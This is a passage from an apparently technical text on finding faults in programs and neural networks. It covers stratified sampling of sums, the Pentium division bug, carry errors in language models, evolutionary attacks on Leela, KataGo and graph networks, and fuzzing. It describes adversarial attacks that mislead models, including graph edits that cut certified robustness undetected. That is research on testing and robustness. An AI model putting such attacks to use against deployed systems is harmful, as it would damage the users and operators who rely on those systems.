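| At least 8 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.054 |
| At least 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00045 |

A tester who tries a million random sums therefore has about a 95% chance of missing the fault. Finding it with 95% confidence takes about 55 million sums. A program that does a million sums per second needs about a minute for this, but a language model that answers one question per second needs nearly two years.

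A tester who suspects that long carries cause errors can try 999,999,999 + 1. The last column adds to 10, and the carry passes through the other eight columns because each contains only a 9.

### Strata and boundaries

The sum 999,999,999 + 1 is a *boundary case*, an input at a point where the correct behaviour changes, here from nine digits to ten. The tester can often find such points from the specification alone, but has to know how the target works to find boundaries that lie inside it.

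A boundary case tests only one input, and a target may handle a well-known case correctly for the wrong reason. To avoid this, the tester can use *stratified sampling*, which divides the inputs into groups by a feature such as the length of the longest carry chain and draws at random within each group. To draw a nine-column chain, the tester picks one of the 45 digit pairs that generate a carry, then eight pairs that add up to 9, and fills the remaining columns at random. There are 4.5 billion such chains. A shorter example is 3,628 + 6,372, which carries in every column but looks like an ordinary sum.

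The tester has to guess which feature matters, but not how the target goes wrong. A bad guess does little harm, because sampling within irrelevant groups is much like sampling at random. The tester can also estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of all inputs.

Number length is the most common feature to fix, because 90% of the whole numbers below 10²⁰ have exactly 20 digits and uniform draws would almost never test short sums. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small language models on every product of one- and two-digit numbers and on random samples of longer products. They then compared accuracy on products with many, few and no carries. Accuracy fell as carries increased, except in products of a three-digit and a four-digit number, where the 1,000 random products included too few without carries to be informative.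 Drawing a fixed number from each carry group would have filled that gap.

### The Pentium division flaw

The best-known arithmetic counterexamples come from Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 users learned that it got some divisions wrong, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

The Pentium does long division in base 4, finding one digit of the quotient at a time and subtracting a multiple of the divisor. It chooses each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by looking it up in a table, where the leading bits of the remainder select the row and those of the divisor select the column. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that five entries that should have been 2 were 0. After the chip reads one of them, the remainder is too large for later digits to correct the error.

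Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculated that random operands in double precision, the usual format for scientific work, produce an error about once in nine billion divisions. The chip reads the five entries far less often than their share of a table with hundreds of entries might suggest.

Edelman's analysis explains why it doesn't. The chip can reach a faulty entry only from the entry directly below it, which Edelman calls the foothold. A path to the fault must enter the foothold from the very top of the region for −2 or the region for −1, and each step works only if particular low-order bits of the remainder are 1. Working backwards through these bits gives a condition on the divisor that Tim Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang had already proved by a different method. When the divisor is scaled to lie between 1 and 2, its first four bits after the binary point must match one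 of five patterns, and the next six must all be 1.

Only 5 in 1,024 random divisors, or about one in 205, meet this condition. Even with an at-risk divisor, Pratt's rate implies only about one error in 44 million divisions. Like the long carry, this failure needs several unlikely things to happen in a row.

The dangerous divisors lie just below 18/16, 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 and 30/16. Real calculations produce such numbers much more often than random draws do, because subtracting a small amount from a round number leaves a long run of ones in binary, just as 1,000 − 1 leaves a run of nines in decimal. Pratt measured this effect by choosing operands in different ways.

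| How the operands are chosen | Divisions per error |
| --- | --- |
| At random, in double precision | 9 billion |
| At random, but with an at-risk divisor | about 44 million |
| By random arithmetic that starts from the number 1 | about 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth | about 400 |

The second row is the estimate above, and the last row counts only errors of at least one part in a million. One such error occurs in 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999, which should give 0.33333329 but gave 0.333329. Intel had estimated that an average user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. At one error per nine billion divisions with random operands, that corresponds to about 900 divisions a day.

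Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, came across the flaw while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. His program also calculated known quantities, such as the number of primes up to a given size, so he could use the published values as an oracle. On 13 June 1994, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, one of these counts did not match. Nicely searched his 3,000 lines of code and for a while blamed a compiler bug he had found in the process.

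On 30 October, Nicely announced that the chip miscalculated 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. The University of Washington's *Intel Division Bug* (2005) reproduces his message in its lecture slides. The divisor is 18,391 less than 3 × 2³⁸, so its scaled value is just below 24/16. Intel's staff had also noticed the error, independently of him.

Coe, an engineer who designed similar circuits, reconstructed the chip's division method from a few wrong quotients. With this model, Coe found much larger errors than Nicely had, including 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which the chip gets wrong by about one part in 16,000.

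Random sampling could also have found the flaw. Pratt estimates that the chip would spend 75 minutes on nine billion divisions, so a few hours of random divisions would have been enough, plus the time to check the answers against a reliable reference. The test would have required a finished chip, since simulating a chip in software is much slower. The check would also have had to be precise, because the error in a quotient of two numbers between 1 and 2 is never more than about 0.00005.

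Hand-built tests might well have done worse than random inputs, which don't depend on the tester's beliefs about the table. Intel said that a script had dropped the missing entries when copying the table. Janeba reports in *The Pentium Problem* that others claimed someone had wrongly proved that the chip would never use them. Pratt points out that a tester who believes an entry is unreachable won't build an input to reach it, even when trying to exercise every part of the table.

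William Kahan's tester for this kind of division combines the two approaches. It picks operands on and near the boundaries between regions of the table. Edelman considers this more likely to reveal a fault than random testing. Kahan had to know the division method but didn't have to decide in advance which entries the chip could reach.

### Sums that language models get wrong

A language model writes an answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To write the correct first digit of 147 + 255 without intermediate steps, the model must already account for the carry from 7 + 5, which makes the middle column carry too.

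Random sampling easily finds some arithmetic errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked several models for just the sum. Accuracy fell with length in three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88%, 63% and 92% of their errors respectively. The model either shifted one number sideways relative to the other or got a carry wrong at a column that added up to 9 or 10, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry.

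About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so a random 75-digit sum contains about 15 of them. If a model gets each one wrong independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p is only 1%, it would fail 14% of sums with 15 close carries. The actual errors roughly fitted this pattern, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

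Testing every length also showed that GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each. A test at 30, 60 and 90 digits would have covered only the lengths where it did better.

Short sums contain fewer difficult columns, so random tests give less clear results. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on 5,000 random sums of three-digit numbers. They examined each model's internal activity as it wrote the first digit of the answer. This activity encoded the second digit fairly well but not the third, which suggested that the models look only one column to the right. A model that does this can't tell whether to carry when that column adds up to 9. They tested this idea with five groups of 100 sums.

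| Sums | Example | Mistral-7B correct | Gemma-7B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the last column only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the middle column | 252 + 163 | 100% | 98% |
| Middle column adds up to 9 and passes on a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 80% |
| Middle column adds up to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

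The random test had included such sums, but only a tenth of random sums have a middle column that adds up to 9, so failing on 14% to 29% of those sums added two or three percentage points to the overall error rate.

Weighting the five groups by how often they occur gives an overall error rate of about 3% for each model. That is close to Gemma's 3.5% on random sums but less than half of Mistral's 6.6%. So Mistral probably has weaknesses outside these groups, and only the random test gives any sign of them.

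The constructed inputs mattered more for Llama-3-8B. It got 99.2% of the random three-digit sums right and almost every sum in the five groups, because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore built six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, in which a carry from the tens column has to pass through the hundreds column to reach the model's first token. Accuracy dropped sharply on the digit that depended on this carry, a failure that no test of three-digit sums, random or constructed, could have found.

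A constructed input can also be too easy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits, grouped by their carries. The models did best, with 96.8% to 100% correct, on sums in which a carry ran through every column, and worst, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct, on sums with digit patterns that suggest carries but contain no long chain of them.

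One reason may be that the long chains were familiar. Dalton searched the models' public post-training data for the test sums, and the only four-digit one he found was 9999 + 1. The 128 sums at each length included only 98 distinct ones. Random six-digit sums rarely repeat, so most of the repeats must be in the constructed groups, and these scores may reflect a few particular sums more than carry chains in general. Drawing the digit pairs at random within each group would have avoided both problems.

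Models have improved a great deal since Bie and colleagues' tests. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without any written working, and all of them when irrelevant counting from 1 to 100 came before the answer. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave models 220 problems, 20 of each length, and room to write out their working. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207, and all three models' errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens.

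These scores provide almost no evidence about how the model handles long carries. Even if all 220 problems had been random 1,000-digit sums, the chance that any of them contained a carry passing through eight further columns would have been only about one in a thousand. A model that adds column by column would probably handle such a carry, but a tester would have to construct sums that contain one to find out.

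## Evolutionary search guided by a score

Constructing inputs requires a suspicion about where the target fails. Without one, the tester can use evolutionary search, which keeps a set of inputs, scores each one by how badly the target handles it, and changes and combines the high scorers to make new inputs. The search needs only the target's outputs, so it works with black-box access and on targets that have no gradient.

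### How the algorithm works

The usual form is the *genetic algorithm*, which runs as follows.

1. Generate a *population* of valid inputs, normally at random.
2. Run the target on each input and compute its *fitness*, the number the search tries to increase, such as the size of the target's error.
3. Select parents. In a *tournament*, the algorithm draws a few inputs at random and keeps the fittest. With two entrants, the winner comes from the worse half of the population one time in four. With ten, this happens about one time in a thousand.
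4. Recombine pairs of parents, so that each offspring takes some parts from one and some from the other.
5. Mutate the offspring with small random changes.
6. Check that the offspring are valid inputs, and repair or discard those that aren't.
7. Form the next population from the offspring and the best of the old inputs, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In their attack on citation graphs, Akhondzadeh and colleagues represent each candidate as a list of links to flip. Recombination joins the start of one list to the end of another, and mutation replaces an entry with a different link. The lists have a fixed length, so no offspring can exceed the permitted number of flips. In some experiments, a second rule limits how many links a single paper may gain. When offspring break this rule, the algorithm keeps the flips that are most common in the current population and drops the ones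 that violate the limit.

Recombination and mutation can escape some dead ends that stop a search that changes one unit at a time. In the earlier two-bit example, a search that accepts only improvements stays at 00 and never reaches the counterexample at 11. If a population holds both 10 and 01, recombination can join the first bit of 10 to the second bit of 01 and produce 11. But both parents are less fit than 00, so this works only if the tournaments are small enough for weaker inputs to win sometimes.

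### Why the score has to be graded

The earlier program that loses any carry passing through eight or more columns gives a wrong answer on about one in 18 million random 20-digit sums. If the fitness is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every sum tried before the first failure scores 0, so selection has no basis for favoring one sum over another.

Suppose instead that the fitness is the length of the longest carry. The search redraws one column at a time and keeps the change unless the carry gets shorter. The column just beyond the carry has a 1 in 20 chance of being redrawn, and a redrawn column has a 1 in 10 chance of adding up to 9. Each extra column therefore takes about 200 tries, and all eight take roughly 1,600. However, a tester who knows enough to score carries could construct the sum directly. Evolutionary search is more useful when the target supplies the score, such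 as a chess program that rates every position on a continuous scale.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the network's accuracy as the fitness when they attacked a whole graph. CoraML's test set has about 280 papers, so each new error lowers the accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, which is enough to rank the candidates. When they attacked a single paper, accuracy could only be 0 or 1, and they note that a genetic algorithm is then practically equivalent to random search. For those attacks they switched to the margin by which the correct label leads, which changes a little with every flip. Programs that either run or crash often have no such margin, so testers commonly use coverage, a record of which parts of the program a test has exercised, instead.

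### Chess positions with two different evaluations

Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on Leela Chess Zero, with a consistency rule as the oracle. They tested four rules:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- **Board transformations.** On a board without pawns or castling rights, direction doesn't matter. Rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
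- **Position mirroring.** This is the earlier rule about exchanging the two players' setups.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should hardly change after Leela plays the move it considers best. A small drift is legitimate, because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

They first tested Leela without evolution, using 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games for three of the rules. Board transformations needed pawnless positions, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 synthetic ones in which each player has the same four pieces. Leela evaluated every position with 400 visits, on its scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount.

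| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 0 |

Large failures are rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

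The genetic algorithm searched for pawnless boards that Leela evaluates differently after a half-turn. The fitness of a board was the difference between the two evaluations. Each run started from 1,000 random boards and lasted up to 20 generations, after which the search began again with new boards, until it had examined 50,000. Recombination exchanged matching pairs of pieces between two boards, such as both players' knights on one for both players' bishops on the other. Mutation picked one of seven changes at random:

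- reflect the board along an axis or a diagonal
- rotate it by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn
- move a piece to any empty square
- move a piece to an adjacent empty square
- play a legal move that captures nothing
- change whose turn it is
- replace a piece with another type for both players

All of these keep the two sides' pieces equal. One of them is partly wasted, because a half-turn only swaps the two boards being compared and doesn't change the fitness.

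Fluri and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random sampling of the same number of boards, using a stronger Leela with 1,600 visits. The algorithm found fewer small inconsistencies but up to nine times as many large ones. Since little theory exists on whether such algorithms converge, they ran it twice more. The counts varied somewhat between the three runs, and the second run found a board whose two evaluations differed by more than 1, a larger difference than any found by random sampling.

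The factor of nine is based on counts of boards, and offspring resemble their parents, so many of the failures may be variations on a few. A complete run uses 20,000 boards, so 50,000 boards allow only two and a half complete runs, or somewhat more if some stopped early. The result shows that the fitness score helps the search find failures, but it is weaker evidence of how many separate weaknesses Leela has.

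More lookahead reduces these failures slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this for recommended moves, using random sampling instead of the genetic algorithm. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. The decline is almost a straight line on a logarithmic plot. At that rate, halving the failures takes two to four times as much lookahead, and no amount of lookahead they tested brought the number of small failures near zero.

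Researchers disagree about how much such a failure matters. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues reported that Stockfish violates similar rules. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, confirmed the finding under the original conditions, which included random positions and a lookahead of only ten half-moves. Stockfish became much more consistent when they used positions from real games and let it look further ahead. For every position they found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. Most of the differences came from the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, which changes when the board is transformed. They concluded that these differences are a feature of how the engine explores moves and that metamorphic testing is not yet effective at finding faults in Stockfish.

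The violations are still errors, and they also occur in positions from real games. For a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead and gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but 2.17 in the mirror image, the difference between a slight edge and a decisive one. But Martin and colleagues' results give reason for caution about evolved positions in particular. A genetic algorithm that may place pieces anywhere favors the positions with the highest fitness, and nothing in Fluri and colleagues' fitness function keeps it near positions that players reach.

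### Adding stones to Go positions

Lan and colleagues avoided that problem by adding their one or two pointless stones to positions from real games, which left an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game. That was few enough to search systematically, without evolution, as long as they minimized the computationally intensive part of each check.

The examiner, KataGo's strongest network with 800 visits, takes the most compute. It is used to confirm that the added stones don't affect the result and that the target's new move is a blunder. Lan and colleagues reduced this compute in three ways.

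The search allowed extra stones only inside territory that one player already controls, where an additional stone usually achieves nothing. It also worked backwards from the end of each game. If a move at some point on the board would gain something late in the game, it would probably have gained something earlier too, so the search can rule that point out for all earlier positions. The proof of this relies on assumptions that usually hold in Go, such as that the order of moves doesn't matter.

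The largest reduction in computation comes from a quick test that rejects more than 99% of the candidates and never rejects a real counterexample. Suppose a counterexample requires the target's estimate of its winning chances to be wrong by at least 0.5, and the examiner's estimate to shift by at most 0.1 when the stones are added. Then the target's estimate on the altered position must differ by at least 0.4 from the examiner's estimate on the *original* position, which has already been computed. If the examiner's estimate on the original position was 0.9 and the target's estimate is still 0.8 after the stones are added, the search can reject the candidate without running the examiner on it.

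Against KataGo's bare network, finding a bad move took an average of about 128,000 runs of the target and 666 calls to the examiner per game. Sending every candidate to the examiner would have taken about 155 times as much computation.

The next table gives the results on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The search counted a move as bad if it lowered the player's winning probability by at least 0.5.

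| KataGo's visits per move | Success with one stone | Success with one or two stones | Positions given to the target, per game | Calls to the examiner, per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no lookahead) | 84% | 100% | 18,347 | 869 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 3,309 | 1,318 |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 6,666 | 2,662 |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 12,466 | 5,487 |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 89,512 | 41,702 |

A little lookahead made KataGo easier to mislead with a single stone, probably because a few visits aren't enough to correct a bad initial evaluation. At 50 visits, the success rate fell, and attacking one game took about 38 million network runs in total, compared with 0.7 million against the network without lookahead.

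Lan and colleagues also showed 100 of the examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after discussion. They recognised every blunder by a network without lookahead, but only 70% of the blunders by programs with lookahead. For the other 30%, the only evidence of an error is an evaluation by the examiner, which is a version of KataGo.

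Wang and colleagues object that the added stones imply a poor move KataGo never chose. This objection applies to every position the method can produce, because the search adds two turns to keep the same player to move, and the target always takes the first, either playing a pointless stone or passing.

Some of the damage seems to come from this false history. Lan and colleagues noticed that the programs rely heavily on the last move. When they averaged the policy network's output over the true order of moves and a reordered one, the success rate against the bare network fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The average still gives half its weight to the misleading order, so these figures don't show how many errors would remain with a plausible history.

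Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a game into the positions they find. That matters to an opponent, but much less to someone who uses KataGo to review games between people, because people do waste moves. In 87% of games from an online Go server, the attack made the networks of four programs, run without search, choose moves that lowered the winning probability by at least 0.7.

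### A direct comparison with gradient attacks

Neither study tried a gradient attack on the same target, so they don't show whether evolution works better than following a gradient. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' attack on graph networks, EvA, allows that comparison. On single papers, EvA did better with two or more flips. On whole graphs, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

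EvA's advantage over the gradient attack varies with the graph and the number of links changed. On a graph of Amazon computer products, changing 1% of the links left the network with 72.9% accuracy under EvA and 77.3% under the gradient attack. With 10% of the links changed, the accuracies were 60.1% and 62.0%, and this gap is smaller than the variation in EvA's result between splits of the data.

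Changing about 5% of the links in citation graphs was enough to lower many networks' accuracy below that of a simple network that ignores citations. One model designed to resist such attacks did not fall below that baseline until 20% or more of the links were changed.

Evolutionary search also makes it easy to change the goal. Some networks come with a certificate, a proof that the prediction for a paper can't change if an attacker alters only a few links. The number of certified papers has no useful derivative, so a gradient attack would need a specially designed substitute. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the share of certified papers as the fitness. The attack reduced that share without changing ordinary accuracy, so checking accuracy on labelled papers wouldn't have revealed the attack.

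These gains require many forward passes because the attack must evaluate every candidate. To save time, it joins many altered copies of the graph into one large graph and evaluates them together. This is practical for a tester with a copy of the network, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that the number of passes may be unrealistic for some attackers.

### What can go wrong

The choice of fitness function can matter more than any other part of the algorithm. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this on CoraML with 10% of the links changed, comparing cross-entropy with plain accuracy. They also compared mutation that may pick any link with mutation that picks only links touching a paper the network still classifies correctly.

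| Fitness | Mutation | Accuracy left after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | any link | 76.9% |
| Cross-entropy | links to papers still classified correctly | 68.8% |
| Accuracy | any link | 48.3% |
| Accuracy | links to papers still classified correctly | 42.0% |

Changing the fitness alone lowered accuracy by 28.6 points, and improving the mutation alone lowered it by 8.1. The first row is close to a 2018 genetic attack that did worse than gradient attacks. Researchers largely dropped the approach afterwards. Testing with only the first-row version would have made the network look far more robust than it is. Mutation can still be improved, and some recent searches have a language model write the changes instead of drawing them at random.

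A badly defined score can also hide failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate 500 pawnless chess positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. They first measured the average gap between the two evaluations, excluding pairs where the model declined to answer or announced a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap, but it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32, so most of DeepSeek's failures never entered its average. A genetic algorithm that used this gap as its fitness would not have been steered toward positions that a model wrongly calls illegal, although that was one of the most common errors. In 818 answers, a model said that one side had more than one king when it had exactly one.

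Evolutionary search would have been unnecessary there anyway, because almost any position exposes the fault. At most 10.6% of the pairs received scores within three pawns of each other. The six models were from late 2025, and five of them answered without reasoning first.

The search can also settle on a *local optimum*, an input that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. Once most of the population descends from the same few parents, recombination produces little new. Larger populations delay this, and in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests they helped more than extra generations. Another remedy is to restart with a fresh population, as Fluri and colleagues did.

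You usually can't tell from a search's own results how far it stopped from the best attack. On a much larger citation graph, EvA with a 10% budget reduced the network's accuracy to 63.5%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the papers into groups and attacked one group after another, each with its own share of the budget. This rules out most of the combinations that the original search could have tried, but it reduced accuracy to 47.6%, so the original search had missed stronger attacks that were available to it.

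No theorem guarantees that evolutionary search works well in practice. If mutation can turn any input into any other, a search that runs forever will eventually try every input, but so will random sampling. A misleading fitness function can make evolutionary search slower than random sampling. In the two-bit example, selection favours 00 over 10 and 01, although only those two are one flip from the counterexample.

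## Fuzzing programs and networks

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The most widely used form uses code coverage to guide the search, instead of the graded score used in evolutionary search. The fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program run code no earlier input reached, even if nothing goes wrong.

### The loop

The best-known fuzzer of this kind is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). It adds instructions to the program that record which branches each run takes and how often. *FairFuzz* (2017), which extends AFL, describes AFL's fuzzing loop.

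1. Put a few inputs supplied by the user, called seeds, in a queue.
2. Pick an input from the queue.
3. Make many copies of it, each with small random changes.
4. Run the program on every copy and record the branches.
5. Add a copy to the queue if its record contains something new, and throw it away otherwise.
6. Save any input that crashes the program, and return to step 2.

The 2018 survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* classifies AFL as an evolutionary algorithm, with the queue as its population. But an input doesn't have to outperform the others to stay in AFL's queue. If each single flip in the two-bit example also made the program take a new branch, AFL would keep both 10 and 01 and could reach the counterexample at 11 from either.

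### Counting the tries

Take a program that reads four characters and crashes on one particular word:

```
read a, b, c, d
if a is "B":
    if b is "U":
        if c is "G":
            if d is "!":
                crash
```

Each character is a byte with 256 possible values. A fuzzer that draws all four at random hits the crash on average once in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) tries. A fuzzer that starts each try from the seed AAAA and changes one byte will never hit it.

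With coverage guidance, a fuzzer can get from AAAA to BUG! by changing one byte at a time. A random change picks the first byte one time in four and turns it into B one time in 256, so producing BAAA takes 1,024 tries on average. The fuzzer stores BAAA because it reaches a new branch. Getting from there to BUAA takes another 1,024 tries on average, as does each of the last two bytes, for a total of 4,096 if the fuzzer always changes its newest input. If it picks from the queue at random, each stage takes longer as the queue grows, and the total is 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 10,240.

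According to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), AFL can run hundreds of inputs per second. The table assumes 500.

| Method | Average tries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four bytes at random | 4.3 billion | 99 days |
| Coverage guidance, random choice from the queue | 10,240 | 20 seconds |
| Coverage guidance, newest input first | 4,096 | 8 seconds |

AFL uses rules of thumb to decide how many mutations to give each stored input, with more going to inputs that cover more of the program, run faster or entered the queue later. A successor, AFLFast, gives more mutations to inputs whose paths the fuzzer has rarely exercised. It found three bugs that AFL missed and found six others seven times faster on average, though this is a small sample. Even with a better choice of inputs, each further bug tends to take exponentially more tries.

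### When one branch hides all the progress

The savings in the example depend on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compares all four characters with "BUG!" in one step, there is only one branch to discover. AAAA and BUGA then leave the same record, so the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries.

One remedy is to measure how close a comparison came to succeeding. van Cuyck, Feldmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution*, describe a test generator for games, Neatest, that does this for one chosen branch at a time. It tries to lower the score

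f = A + D / (D + 1)

where A is the number of conditions that still lie between the run and the branch, and D is how far the nearest unmet condition was from being true. If the program checks whether x is 1,000, then x = 990 gives D = 10 and a fraction of 0.91, while x = 999 gives 0.5. The fraction is always below 1, so getting past a condition always counts for more than getting closer to one.

Neatest tests games with small neural networks that play them, because the games are partly random and a fixed list of key presses would soon stop working. It evolves the networks, and counts a branch as reached only if the network reaches it again in ten randomised games.

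The distance can mislead the search. In one game the player has to touch a door behind a wall, so the networks learn to get as near as the wall allows and stay there. Van Cuyck and colleagues let the tester specify a few waypoints for the networks to reach in turn. On 13 small games, networks trained this way covered 7% more branches than networks trained to reach the branches directly.

They also point out that covering every branch of a game's code is often not the same as playing the game as intended. A Go program is an even clearer example, because it probably runs nearly all of its playing code within a few moves, so code coverage would not lead a tester to the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges.

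### Differential testing

Fuzzers usually treat a crash as the oracle because this requires no knowledge of what the program is meant to do. Tools such as AddressSanitizer extend this oracle by stopping the program as soon as it touches memory outside the areas it has reserved. But a sorting routine can lose an element without crashing or touching memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes faults of this kind as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that automated tools rarely detect them.

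*Differential testing* finds such faults by comparing the target's output with that of a reference program. The reference must be correct and the input valid. If the task is defined only for positive numbers, two correct programs may treat −3 differently. When a task has several right answers, the comparison must accept any of them.

Programs written by language models are a natural target for fuzzing because the benchmarks that score them come with reference solutions. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that these tests missed many incorrect programs.

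One HumanEval problem is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests had common elements such as 2, 3 and 4. Standard Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places each small whole number by its remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order anyway. An added test had 1, 6 and 8 in common. Since 8 goes into slot 0, the function returns 8, 1, 6.

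The faulty line runs on every input, so the first test already covers it. A fuzzer that kept only inputs with new coverage would not favor the lists that expose the error.

### How EvalPlus made its tests

Liu and colleagues' system, EvalPlus, first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asks for difficult inputs. ChatGPT can satisfy requirements that a simple generator can't, such as that a string must be a palindrome, but calling it for every test would be slow and costly. So EvalPlus makes the rest by mutating ChatGPT's inputs. It doesn't use coverage to choose its inputs.

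The mutations depend on the data's type. Whole numbers go up or down by 1. Lists lose, repeat or gain an item, or one of their items changes by the rule for its own type. Strings lose or repeat a piece. These rules nearly always produce valid data, whereas a random change to the text "[6, 8, 1]" would often produce something that isn't a list. Liu and colleagues also added explicit conditions to the problems, such as n > 0, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

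HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both benchmarks and scored each by the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Scores fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% on HumanEval+, depending on k. Two open models based on CodeLlama beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

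Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues picked out a subset that reached the same branches, caught the same deliberately planted bugs (such as a "<" changed to "≤"), and rejected the same wrong solutions by other models. The subset averaged 16.1 tests per problem and was about as effective as the full set, but they had to generate and run the full set before they could pick it.

The models behind these results are now outdated. The benchmark is still in use, for instance in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), but scores on benchmarks of this kind have since approached the maximum. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a 2026 position paper, argues that progress must now be measured with machine-checked proofs, because a proof covers every valid input.

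### Neuron coverage

A neural network performs the same calculation on every input, so a single test usually covers all of its code. In 2017 the testing tool DeepXplore introduced an alternative to code coverage called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzing loop that uses this measure. The fuzzer changes a stored input, pulls it back into the permitted range and runs the network. It stores the changed input if a neuron exceeds the threshold for the first time or the output is wrong. Each stored input gets a weight that depends on which of these happened, and the fuzzer picks the next input with probability proportional to its weight.

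In the two-bit example, suppose one neuron is active when the first bit is 1 and another when the second bit is 1. The inputs 10 and 01 bring neuron coverage to 100%, so the counterexample at 11 adds no coverage. A program has to run a faulty line for the fault to show, but a network has no such line, and an error may come from a combination of neurons that have each been active before. Recording combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and each pair has four possible states.

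One later measure divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another, neural coverage (NLC), adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC isn't a proper coverage measure because adding tests can lower it.

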